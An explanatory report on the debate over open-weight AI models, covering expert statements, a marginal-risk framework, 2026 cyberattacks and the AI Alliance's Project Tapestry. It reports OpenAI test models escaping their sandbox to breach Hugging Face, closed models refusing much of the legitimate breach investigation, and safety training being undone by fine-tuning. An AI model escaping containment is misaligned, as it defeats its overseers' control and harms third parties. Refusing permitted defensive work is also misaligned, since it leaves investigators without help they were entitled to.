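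Ng applied the analogy to compute thresholds. A motor of 100 horsepower can do more damage than one of 2 horsepower, but either could go into a dangerous medical device or a weapon. Similarly, he argued, both small and large models can give bad medical advice or produce disinformation. He criticized Biden's executive order for using the amount of computation behind a model to judge its risk. Surman and François had welcomed much of that order a month earlier.

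Ng supported some regulation. He proposed stricter rules for applications that carry more risk or reach more people, so a company whose chatbot talks to 100 million users would face heavier duties than a research project with 100 users. He wanted large platforms to give government agencies, academics and journalists the information they need to find problems. He also asked Congress to fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to work out how likely various disasters are.

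The motor analogy shows why size is a crude measure of danger. It works less well for a model that can already do the harmful thing. Someone with a motor still has to build the weapon, but a language model can write convincing fraudulent emails on request. If a batch of motors overheats, the motor manufacturer is at fault whatever appliances they end up in, which is close to Surman's point about prejudice in a model.

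Published weights are also hard to classify under either man's distinction. Ng described AI technology as software that sits in a company's data centre and is not yet available to end users, and an application as something that engineers build for a particular purpose. A model that anyone can download is available to the public but has no particular purpose, so it fits neither description. LeCun divided research from products, but a downloadable model can be both a research result and something "in the hands of people". Whether Meta's Llama models would have faced any rules under his approach would have depended on whether legislators treated them as research or as products.

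Ng's doubts about extinction supported his view of regulation. He told the senators that he had spoken with many of the leading people who worried about it and "I just don't get it". As an illustration he broke one scenario into three steps and estimated each. A leading AI system would have to adopt a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 0.1 per cent), other leading systems would have to fail to raise the alarm or stop it (less than 1 per cent), and the rogue system would have to gain the means to kill everyone (less than 1 per cent). Taking the upper figures gives:

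1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

The 1 in 10 million would be the chance over a century. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable. The result depends heavily on the inputs, since 10 per cent at each step would give 1 in 1,000, ten thousand times higher. Each figure must also be the chance of that step once the earlier ones have happened. If companies train their systems in similar ways, a fault that turned one system against people might well be present in the others, which would make them poor guards against it. The method is still useful, because people can use it to identify which step they disagree about.

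Surman and Ng both opposed licensing, asked for more transparency and wanted open source to flourish. They disagreed about what the developer of a general-purpose model should owe the public before anyone has built a product with it. Ng linked to the Mozilla statement in his own submission, and nothing in the statement would have stopped either man from linking to it.

### Who had also signed the Statement on AI Risk?

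At least two of the 82, Bruce Schneier and Audrey Tang, also signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about extinction. The Center released that statement on 30 May 2023, five months before Mozilla's.

Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, explained his signature two days later in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*. He wrote that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence as placing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as a risk "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and he admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". He also said he should learn not to sign group statements, though he signed Mozilla's in the autumn.

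Schneier therefore should not be counted as someone who feared extinction and still preferred open models. Tang may have held both views, but signing both texts doesn't establish that. A person can sign both without contradiction because the two texts address different subjects.

People at the same organisation also signed different statements. Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI signed Mozilla's, while their colleagues Curtis Huebner, the group's head of alignment research, and Lucia Quirke signed the Center's. Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, signed the Center's, and two Mila researchers, Richards and Irina Rish, signed Mozilla's. Working on open models is evidently a poor predictor of whether someone worries about extinction.

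We can infer little about the other 80 from the small overlap. Some, like Ng, had openly rejected the extinction argument. Others may never have been invited to sign, or may have shared the worry but disliked the sentence.

### What can a count of signatures prove?

LeCun claimed in 2023 that most academics were on the side of open AI research, according to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*. He was answering Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had all signed the Center's May statement. Signature counts don't settle whether he was right. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that the May statement had more than 350 signatories when it came out. Mozilla's had more than four times as many within a week.

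But the two groups were answering different questions, and one person could agree with both statements. The signatories also had different backgrounds. Roose described the May signatories as executives, researchers and engineers working in AI, whereas Mozilla said its signatories included activists, educators and journalists. Neither organisation asked a random sample of experts or recorded how many people read the text and declined to sign.

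Without that number, no one can turn a total into a percentage. If all 1,821 of Mozilla's signatories had been AI experts, they would have been 18 per cent of a field of 10,000 people and under 2 per cent of a field of 100,000. Even 18 per cent would not mean that the other 82 per cent disagreed. A survey asking a random sample of researchers the same specific question, such as whether governments should ever forbid the release of a model's weights, would be much better evidence for or against LeCun's claim.

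The signatures of Schneier, Narayanan, Raji and many others still show that some serious experts in late 2023 objected to keeping powerful models closed, and that the objections did not come only from companies with open models to promote.

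## Does public access make AI models safer?

The Mozilla signatories wrote that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, "not more dangerous". Most of the experience behind that belief comes from open-source software. The record for AI models up to December 2026 is mixed. Researchers have used open weights for work that closed services did not allow, and one company used an open model to investigate an attack on itself. But abusers have also used open image models to make sexual pictures of real people. The evidence on cyberattacks is less reassuring than it was in 2024.

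### How outsiders repair software

A trained person can read a program's source code. Kapoor and colleagues reproduce code from the open-source operating system Zephyr that copied incoming data into memory without checking whether it would fit. An oversized message could spill into neighbouring memory and perhaps let an attacker take control. Anyone who reads the code can point to the faulty line. The maintainers can then add a length check and publish a new version, which removes the flaw from every device whose owner installs it and leaves the rest of the program working as before.

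Open-source projects do this on a large scale. The project behind the core of Linux, a widely used open-source operating system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month of 2026. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) attributes the figure to Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who said AI was speeding up both the finding and the fixing. Horne also said that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in one update, so the figure doesn't prove that open code is safer than closed code.

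Attackers can read open code too. The NCSC expects people to use AI extensively to look for flaws in open-source software because the code is accessible, according to Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*. Openness helps when maintainers learn of a flaw and users install the fix before somebody exploits it.

### Why weights are harder to repair

If a language model tends to invent court cases, nobody can point to a single weight at fault, because the tendency depends on a great many weights at once. Developers usually deal with it by training the model further, which can change its behaviour elsewhere. Outsiders can discover the problem by trying the model out, whether it is open or closed. But they often lack the training data, which is in some ways a closer equivalent of source code than the weights are. Kapoor and colleagues point out that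 anyone studying how a bias in the data becomes a bias in the model needs to see the data, and open developers don't commonly publish it.

The people running the model also have to install the repair. The owner of a device with the Zephyr flaw has a good reason to update, because the flaw leaves the device open to attack. A fraudster has no such reason to update his model, and he can undo the repair if he does. Yang and colleagues found in a 2023 paper, listed by Kapoor and colleagues, that minimal fine-tuning could subvert a model's safety training.

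Not having to update a model is sometimes an advantage. A company that has carefully tested an open model can keep using that exact version, whereas a closed provider might change its model without much warning. *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, the research agenda from Mozilla and Columbia's San Francisco meeting, lists this as a benefit of openness. Researchers benefit too, because closed developers regularly retire models, and nobody can repeat experiments on a model that is no longer available.

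The participants in that meeting preferred a different comparison with software. Security professionals have argued for decades about whether to publish tools that find weaknesses in computer systems, since attackers can use them too. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* quotes two officials of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Cable and Black, who described a consensus that publishing such tools helps defenders more than attackers. They added that many attackers will get the tools anyway.

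This comparison suits AI models better than the one with bug-fixing, because the dispute is mostly about who gains from having the model. But the argument that attackers would get the tools anyway is weaker for an expensive model. A competent hacker can write a scanning tool, whereas Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices. Few criminals could do that themselves. Most would have to use a published model, steal one, or get access to somebody else's.

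### Research that needed the weights

Published research provides more direct evidence of useful scrutiny than any analogy. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) compared more than 250 publications that used open language models in ways that required the weights with more than 130 that used closed models. Their employer, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that five of eight broad uses were possible only with the weights, two mostly needed them and one did not need them.

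The study shows that open weights make more kinds of research possible. Miller and colleagues chose the 250 publications because each needed open weights, so the study can't show what share of all research needs them. Several of the uses have little to do with safety, such as compressing a model so it costs less to run, or measuring how well a chip runs it.

The 11 papers that Kapoor and colleagues list as examples are more relevant to this question. Wang and colleagues used the internal components of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released openly in 2019, to explain one of its behaviours. Kirchenbauer and colleagues worked on watermarks, hidden patterns that identify machine-written text. Patil and colleagues looked for ways to stop people from extracting sensitive information from a model. The list also includes the attack on closed chatbots that Surman described to the senators. Kapoor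 and colleagues also mention a project by Park and colleagues that needed a model without safety filters to simulate how people behave online, including their toxic comments.

All this supports the signatories' belief that outsiders with access make discoveries, but it is less clear that outsiders need the weights of the most capable models. GPT-2 was already several years old when Wang and colleagues analyzed its internals, so a rule that covered only frontier models would not have affected their work. Such a rule would still hinder some research, because researchers need stronger models to study abilities that weaker ones lack. It would hinder more as the gap between the permitted and forbidden models widened.

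Some research needs only part of what an open developer releases. One standard way to score a safety filter uses the probabilities the filter assigns to its answers. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* notes that closed services such as GPT-4 did not supply the probabilities this method requires. A company could have supplied them without publishing any weights.

### Who does the safety work on an open model?

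The San Francisco meeting brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists. Twelve of them had spent six weeks on a 40-page background paper. The research agenda, which they updated in April 2025, has five directions:

- ways for affected communities to take part in designing safety measures;
- filters that developers can adapt and that work on images and sound as well as text;
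- a clearer map of the safety tools available for open models, and of what is missing;
- protections for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user;
- harms that the usual lists of AI risks leave out, such as military uses and damage to the environment.

For child safety, the participants found no open benchmark for testing a model and few tools for fine-tuning one. Existing filters mostly recognised abuse images already on file, so newly generated images could get past them.

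These gaps matter particularly for open models. Most companies that sell access to a closed model build some filters into the service, but a developer who downloads weights has to find filters and make them work together. The participants complained that the tools often duplicated one another or were incompatible. An experienced team may get better protection than a closed service offers, because it can fit the filters to its own users, but a small company in a hurry may have no protection at all.

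The paper concludes that openness "can enhance safety", partly through independent scrutiny. This is the judgement of well-informed people at a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia paid for. Many of them came from organisations that publish or promote open models. The participants did not test whether open models cause less harm than closed ones.

They also focused on accidents and on deliberate misuse by people with little skill, and mostly set aside attacks by experienced adversaries. They had good reason, because careless deployment already does harm. One of their examples is speech-recognition software that added imaginary treatments to patients' medical records. But this focus means the agenda does little to answer Seger and colleagues, who worried about dangerous abilities in more capable models.

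### Six steps for measuring marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues published their framework in early 2024. They based it on the way computer-security specialists analyse threats, and it has six steps:

1. **Threat identification.** Say who might misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. **Existing risk.** Establish how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. **Existing defences.** Describe what already protects people, such as spam filters or criminal law, and how well it works.
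4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Show what open models add to the harm. The comparison can be with web search, older tools or a closed model, but a closed model's safeguards count only as far as they work in practice.
5. **Ease of defending.** Ask whether people could adapt to the new risk, perhaps by using open models themselves.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what would have to be true for the conclusion to hold.

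For each of seven kinds of misuse, they then scored how fully one earlier study that discussed openness had covered the steps. The table shows the scores.

| Misuse studied | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | Ease of defending | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised email scams | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Cyberattacks | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
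| Disinformation | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Voice-cloning scams | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Sexual images made without consent | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Child sexual abuse material | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Six of the seven studies were incomplete, and four had no evidence on marginal risk. One of those four was the paper by Seger and colleagues, which Kapoor and colleagues scored only on cyberattacks. The paper described the creation of malicious software in broad terms but did not show that open models had contributed to any incident.

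Kapoor and colleagues noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. Such a study cannot show by itself whether open models add risk. Several of the scorers had signed the Mozilla statement, and some worked at Meta, Hugging Face or Mozilla's AI company, so they had a stake in the outcome. But they applied some of the same scepticism to their own side, writing that the economic benefits of open models were largely undocumented.

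The one complete study, by Thiel and colleagues, provided little support for open release. Photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1 per cent of the abuse material on the forums they examined, but most of the computer-generated material was made with Stable Diffusion, an openly released family of image models.

Kapoor and colleagues reached a similar view about fake sexual images of adults made without consent. People had made such pictures with Photoshop for years, and a Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000. Open image models made it easier for unskilled people to produce pictures of a chosen person. Users could easily get round the filters, and some of the models ran on a phone. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable and recommended acting against models tailored to making these pictures and against the pictures' distribution.

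This is a counterexample to the Mozilla statement's general claim. Journalists and researchers exposed the abuse, but this scrutiny did not take the models away from the people using them.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework has some limits. It provides no method for weighing a risk against the benefits of release, and it can't assess dangers that nobody has thought of. The analysis also leaves out scenarios in which AI systems take control from people. Someone who worries mainly about such scenarios could accept every score in the table and still oppose the release of more capable models.

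### A worked case: finding flaws in software

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to the automated search for security flaws.

The people who might misuse a model to find software flaws range from lone hackers to governments. In 2024 they already had other tools, including fuzzers, which feed software many unusual inputs to see what breaks it. Attackers also have an advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. But defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders who report flaws, and build systems in layers so that one flaw is not enough to get in.

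On marginal risk, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models to automate the search for flaws in code. They showed the faulty Zephyr code to ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, and both models found the problem. For this flaw, at least, keeping Llama's weights private would have done little to hinder an attacker. OpenAI could in theory monitor ChatGPT for abuse, but a request to find flaws in code can look the same from an attacker as from the programmer.

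Defending seemed fairly easy too. Researchers had used language models to help a popular fuzzer test more of a program's code, and Google was using them to explain what malicious files do. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low.

Their last step was to list the assumptions behind this conclusion: that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that improvements in models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. These assumptions were reasonable in early 2024 but look less secure now.

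### How far open models had caught up by 2026

Open models have become much more capable since Llama 2. The British government's AI Security Institute tested leading models on cyber tasks. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months.

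This lag limits the marginal risk of an open release, because a closed model has usually reached the same level several months earlier and the ability is not wholly new. The lag also gives defenders time to prepare, but it has shrunk by about two or three months. The Decoder reported that the open models are also much cheaper to run and that users can easily bypass their safeguards.

Some open models have few safeguards to bypass. British and American government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found it the strongest open-weight model on offensive cyber tasks, though well behind the leading American models. According to The Decoder, it did not refuse to help with attacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation of GLM-5.2 with a similar result. These results suggest that public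 access alone is not enough to make a model safe. They may reflect how little the developers spent on safeguards more than the models' openness, but outsiders with full access had not made up for it.

The evidence on biology is also dated. Kapoor and colleagues cited two 2024 studies, by Mouton and colleagues and by Patwardhan and colleagues, which found that language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. Those studies tested the models of the time. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now do better than experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology and at troubleshooting laboratory problems. External data in the same report put open models four to eight months behind closed ones. A model that does well on such tests may still be unable to guide a novice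 through real laboratory work, but the 2024 studies can't settle whether current models significantly increase access to dangerous information.

### The breach of Hugging Face, July 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The system got in through a malicious dataset, spread to several internal groups of computers over a weekend and obtained some internal data and credentials. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models.

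To find out what had happened, its staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the material to leading closed models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, through commercial services. The log contained real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to a later report by Hugging Face, quoted in Fortune (2026), the models "refused a large part of that work". The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The credentials in the log never left the company.

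The attack came from OpenAI's own models. OpenAI said on 21 July that models it was testing had escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released.

The episode is good evidence that open models help defenders. Two of the benefits would apply in other incidents: no outside company decides whether a request looks suspicious, and confidential data stays in-house. But these benefits did not come from public scrutiny, because nobody had made GLM-5.2 safer by inspecting it. The model was useful partly because it did not refuse to help, which would also make it useful to an attacker.

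The breach also shows that keeping weights private doesn't guarantee safety, since OpenAI's models did the damage while OpenAI had full control of the weights. But the failure was in containment during testing, and a developer that planned to publish its weights could make the same mistake. Closed providers could solve part of the investigators' problem by giving verified security teams a version with fewer restrictions. Hugging Face, which has a commercial interest in open models, wrote that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

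Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model vetted and ready to run before an attack. Many would find that difficult. *Beyond Release* (2025) explains that published weights are useful in practice only to people with the computing infrastructure to run them. Hugging Face had the machines and the staff, but a small hospital or a local council probably would not.

### Open models in the attacks of autumn 2026

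On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. The attackers used software designed for testing the security of computer networks with their owners' permission. The NCSC attributed the low cost of the attacks largely to the wide availability of this software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). These resellers sell unauthorised access to models, so criminals can use closed models too.

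The report is the best evidence so far that open models help attackers in practice. The NCSC had forecast that capable open releases would probably make it easier to build AI tools for both attack and defence. But the November explanation covers open models and resold access together, so it does not show how much of the rise came from open models. The agency also said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were fast, thorough and cheap, but noisy and therefore easy to detect.

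Other evidence suggests that many attackers still prefer closed models. *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (Axios, July 2026) quoted an expert who said hackers were more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models required more technical skill and computing power. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used its models to write malicious software, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

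Anthropic's bans confirm the signatories' point that people abuse proprietary models too, but they also show that a closed developer can detect abuse and cut it off. The figures can't show which kind of model attackers prefer, because Anthropic sees only its own customers. Mishcon de Reya adds that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid being monitored.

Kapoor and colleagues' "low" rating for automated flaw-finding therefore needs revising. They found no evidence of successful malicious use of open models, but the NCSC now names those models among the reasons that attacks have become cheap. Kapoor and colleagues also assumed that defenders would have better access to the best tools, which looks doubtful after the closed models refused to help Hugging Face. David Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more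 than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

How much risk open models now add is unknown. An attacker without one could buy model access from an illegal reseller instead, perhaps at a higher price and with a greater risk of losing it. To measure the difference, investigators would need to record which model was used in each attack and track what attackers do after a provider cuts them off.

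## What is the AI Alliance, and what has it done?

The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched on 5 December 2023, is an organisation with members and projects, whereas the Mozilla statement was a text for individuals to sign. At first the Alliance planned mostly to build and share technology, and its announcement mentioned regulation only once. By late 2026 it had a trade association that was raising money to fight rules it feared would block open models. The Alliance was also trying to train a large model across several countries.

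### The 57 founding partners

In its launch announcement, the AI Alliance named 57 partners and collaborators, including IBM and Meta. They fall roughly into these groups:

| Type | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and their institutes | 20 | Yale, Imperial College London, University of Tokyo |
| Software and other companies | 11 | Red Hat, LangChain, Sony Group |
| Companies that develop or host models | 8 | IBM, Meta, Hugging Face, Stability AI |
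| Non-profit bodies | 7 | Linux Foundation, MLCommons, Cleveland Clinic |
| Chip, computer and cloud companies | 6 | AMD, Intel, Dell, Oracle |
| Public research bodies | 5 | NASA, National Science Foundation, CERN |

Companies made up 25 of the 57, slightly less than half. Some would fit in two rows, and Red Hat belongs to IBM.

Partners' involvement varied. The director of the National Science Foundation described a plan to offer the Alliance's tools to researchers through the National AI Research Resource, a government pilot programme. NASA's chief science data officer said only that the agency was "excited about efforts like the AI Alliance". Neither official took a position on regulation, so NASA's partnership does not show that it opposed licensing.

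The Alliance's website said its members had a combined $80 billion in research and development, 400,000 students and 100,000 staff, according to Campus Technology's *IBM and Meta Launch Global AI Alliance with Dozens of Partners* (2023). By contrast, Sriram Raghavan, an IBM vice-president, spoke of "millions of students" in an interview in *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate* (Lazzaro, 2023). These totals describe what the members were already doing, not what the Alliance itself could spend.

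### Who was missing?

Lazzaro pointed out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were not on the list. Microsoft was also missing, as ITPro noted in its headline, *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* Futurum Group's *The Push for Open Systems* noted that Nvidia and the largest cloud companies were absent. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had formed their own group, the Frontier Model Forum, in July.

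Darío Gil, the head of IBM Research, complained that the year's discussion of AI had centred on "a very small number of institutions". He declined to name them, saying "You know who" (Weiss, 2023, *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*).

Several supporters of open models were missing too, including Mozilla and Mistral. The 82 names on Mozilla's page include staff from six developers and distributors of open models, but only two of the six, Meta and Hugging Face, were founding partners of the Alliance. The absences don't prove a split, because an organisation might have declined to join or not been invited. They also didn't rule out later cooperation, as an Nvidia employee took part in an Alliance workshop in May 2026.

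### What did the founders promise?

The announcement set six objectives:

- benchmarks, evaluation standards and a catalogue of vetted tools for safety, security and trust;
- open foundation models, including multilingual and scientific ones;
- software to support a wider range of AI chips;
- training in AI skills, and research with universities;
- educational material for the public and policymakers on benefits, risks and "precision regulation";
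- events and initiatives to encourage safe, open development.

Members were to form working groups on these topics, and a governing board and a technical oversight committee were to set standards for the projects. Gil told Weiss that the founders were still working out the governance and might create a separate non-profit. Members would launch and run their own projects, which others could join.

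The founders had not agreed on what "open" meant, and Raghavan wanted a working group to describe different levels of openness. The announcement did not require members to publish their models. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the shared tools would help "whether models are shared openly or not". Without a publishing requirement, a chip company or a hospital could easily join, but membership was weak evidence of how open an organisation was.

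### What does IBM mean by "precision regulation"?

The announcement mentions only one kind of law, "precision regulation", and does not define it. IBM had used the phrase since January 2020, when it published a policy paper ahead of a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Fortune (2020) described IBM's aim as rules stricter than industry alone might produce but milder than governments might otherwise impose.

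In that paper, which IBM (2023) later reissued, regulation starts with how a company intends to use AI. The company quickly assesses the possible harm, considering who will use the system, how much they will rely on it and how much it will do without a human. If the risk looks high, the company assesses it more fully and keeps records that others can audit. A system that ranks job applicants would therefore need much more scrutiny than one that recommends songs.

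IBM also wanted companies to appoint a lead official for AI ethics, tell people about the AI they use, explain important decisions and test for bias. It divided responsibility between "providers", who supply research and tools, and "owners", who train or operate the models in commercial use. For bias testing it preferred agreed standards to "new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements". Companies that certified that they met recognised standards might get some protection from liability.

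A company with a completely closed model could have met every demand in the paper, because IBM specified that disclosure would not include source code or trade secrets. Christina Montgomery recommended the same approach to senators in May 2023, but conceded that some makers of AI tools might need a licence.

IBM connected precision regulation with open models on the day the Alliance launched. In a policy post that Futurum Group quotes at length, Joshua New of the IBM Policy Lab urged governments to regulate applications of AI, whether open or closed, and to reject "regulating technology rather than its application". New also opposed a licensing regime, a firmer position than Montgomery's answer in May. The Alliance did not say that it opposed licensing, although its objective would imply this if read in IBM's sense. Most of its partners had no part in writing IBM's policy.

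Like other rules based on use, precision regulation could leave nobody responsible for checking whether an open-weight model could help someone make a weapon. IBM did write that everyone involved in developing a system shares some responsibility for testing its security and robustness, which could cover the original developer. But the paper came out almost three years before ChatGPT and was mainly about problems such as unfair automated decisions.

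Gil described the Alliance's political plans more openly in an article for Fortune (2023) than the announcement did. He wrote that the Alliance would "advocate for the value of open innovation" to policymakers and regulators, among others. O'Brien (2023), covering the launch for the Associated Press, observed that technology leaders were asking for regulation while "lobbying hard" for rules that suited them.

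### One coalition becomes two non-profits

On 20 June 2025, the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had become two non-profit organisations: a research and education lab, covered by section 501(c)(3) of US tax law, and a technology and advocacy association, covered by section 501(c)(6).

A 501(c)(3) organisation is a charity, and donors can usually deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, it may do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates for office. A 501(c)(6) organisation, such as a chamber of commerce, promotes the shared interests of a line of business and can lobby for them without the charity's limit. Its members can usually deduct their dues as a business expense, except for the part that pays for lobbying. With both kinds of organisation, the Alliance can ask a foundation to fund a dataset and companies to fund a campaign about legislation.

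The Alliance described both bodies as registered in 2025. But in November 2026, the footer of its *Blogs* page still listed the charity's application for tax-exempt status as pending, so donors could not yet be sure that their gifts would be tax-deductible.

Anthony Annunziata of IBM and an unnamed representative of Meta were to co-chair both boards. The other seats went to people from member organisations such as MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, and Common Crawl, which collects web pages for research. A steering committee drawn from 20 members would guide the projects.

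Meta's role in running the Alliance is unclear. In April 2026, the Alliance's *Leadership* page still had "To be announced" beside Meta on both boards, and by June Meta was gone from the Alliance's list. By late November, Annunziata was no longer on the *Leadership* page, and none of the charity's five listed board members was from IBM or Meta. But IBM was still supplying staff. The Alliance's European lead works at IBM Research in Zurich, and its head of technology, Dean Wampler, attended the May workshop under both the Alliance's name and IBM's.

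The AI Alliance has grown from 57 member organisations at launch to more than 180 in June 2025 and 205 in 29 countries by mid-2026, according to Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*. For part of that time, organisations could apply only by invitation. The association now invites companies to apply for paid membership.

### What do members' dues pay for?

On the association's 2026 membership page, the AI Alliance describes "a major threat that regulation could significantly block open source AI models". It calls the other side "well-organized and well-funded" but doesn't name its opponents or a particular bill. Membership dues pay for policy and advocacy work in 2026 and 2027, including a public campaign, published explainers and education for Congress, the administration and federal agencies. The association also wants to write an AI policy framework like the Clinton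 administration's 1997 framework for internet commerce.

Influence over policy depends on how much a member pays. Platinum members get a seat on the policy steering committee, and gold members can vote for the committee. Silver members and start-ups can join working groups and attend events, but their basic benefits don't include a seat or a vote. A start-up may depend more on open models than a large computer company does, yet it has less say over what the association tells Congress. The association's views also don't necessarily represent the universities among the Alliance's 200 or so members.

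The two non-profits have set joint fundraising targets of more than $100 million and 10,000 GPU-years of donated computing. A GPU is the kind of chip that developers commonly use to train AI models, and a GPU-year is one of them running for a year. If each chip managed about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is realistic for a good chip of the early 2020s, the donation would provide:

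10,000 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP

This is more than three times the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B, and above the 10^26 threshold in Biden's executive order. These figures are targets rather than donations received, and the Alliance would probably divide the computing among many projects. But if it reached the target and used all of the computing to train a single model, it would be the kind of developer that compute thresholds were meant to cover.

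### LeCun leaves Meta and joins the Alliance

Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he signed the Mozilla statement in 2023. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta, and he then co-founded AMI Labs, a start-up that develops world models, AI systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. On 8 April 2026, the AI Alliance (2026) appointed him its chief science adviser and launched Project Tapestry, an attempt to train advanced open models through a group of institutions. By November he was also on the charity's board.

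LeCun now asks for more than published weights. "Open weights alone do not make pretraining participatory," he argues in the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. By the time a company publishes the weights, it has already chosen the data and the design. This was the case with Meta's Llama models, which *Project Tapestry* groups with GPT-4 and Claude as models that one organisation trained under its own control.

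Tapestry is meant for countries and institutions that want "sovereign" AI, which they control themselves. Many can't afford to train a leading model alone, and people may not use a local model that performs much worse than a foreign one. Tapestry's members would train a base model together, and each could then adapt it to its own languages, laws and needs. They would share the largest cost, but they would have to agree on a great deal, including whose contributions to accept.

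### How can several sites train one model without pooling their data?

Tapestry's designers call their method consortium training. It has four steps, which the participants repeat:

1. A coordinator sends each site a copy of the base model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for hundreds or thousands of steps.
3. The site subtracts the original weights from the new ones and sends back only the differences, called weight deltas.
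4. The coordinator reviews the deltas, combines them and adds the result to the base model.

In the simplest version, the coordinator averages the deltas. Suppose one weight in the base model is 0.50, and training changes it to 0.56 at an Indian site and 0.52 at an Australian one. The deltas are +0.06 and +0.02, which average +0.04, so that weight becomes 0.54 in the new base model. The coordinator does the same for each of the model's billions of weights. Tapestry builds on a 2023 method called DiLoCo, which uses a second optimisation procedure to calculate from the deltas how far to move the shared weights.

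Sites exchange deltas infrequently because the files are large. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about 19 minutes. Inside a data centre, chips can exchange corrections at every step over much faster links. Institutions on different continents would spend nearly all their time waiting if they did that over the internet.

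Participants in the Paris workshop discussed four ways for members to handle their data, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*. Members could share data freely, let the consortium train on it without redistributing it, keep it on their own computers and return only model updates, or use it solely for a private version of the model. A national library might choose the first option for old books, and a hospital might choose the third or fourth for patient records.

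Keeping the records at the hospital doesn't guarantee they stay secret. Researchers have reconstructed training data from gradients, the corrections a model receives at a single training step. The AI Alliance's Project Tapestry argues that deltas are less risky because they mix the effects of many steps, which is plausible. But a model can also memorise a passage and later repeat it to someone else. At an event in July 2026, Wampler told the AI Alliance's audience that preventing this was one of the hard parts of the project. Developers can limit how much any one example affects the model, though this usually makes it somewhat less accurate. Project Tapestry's technical website still lists defining the privacy guarantees as a task for one of the working groups.

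The coordinator also has considerable power, since it decides which updates go into the base model. Tapestry responds with a principle it calls "anti-capture," under which no participant should be able to take over the model or withdraw it from the others. In Project Tapestry's small prototype, *Tapestry Consortium Training PoC*, the coordinator rejects updates below a set quality and caps how much any one site can contribute. Wampler also wants a record of every update so that the group can undo a bad one.

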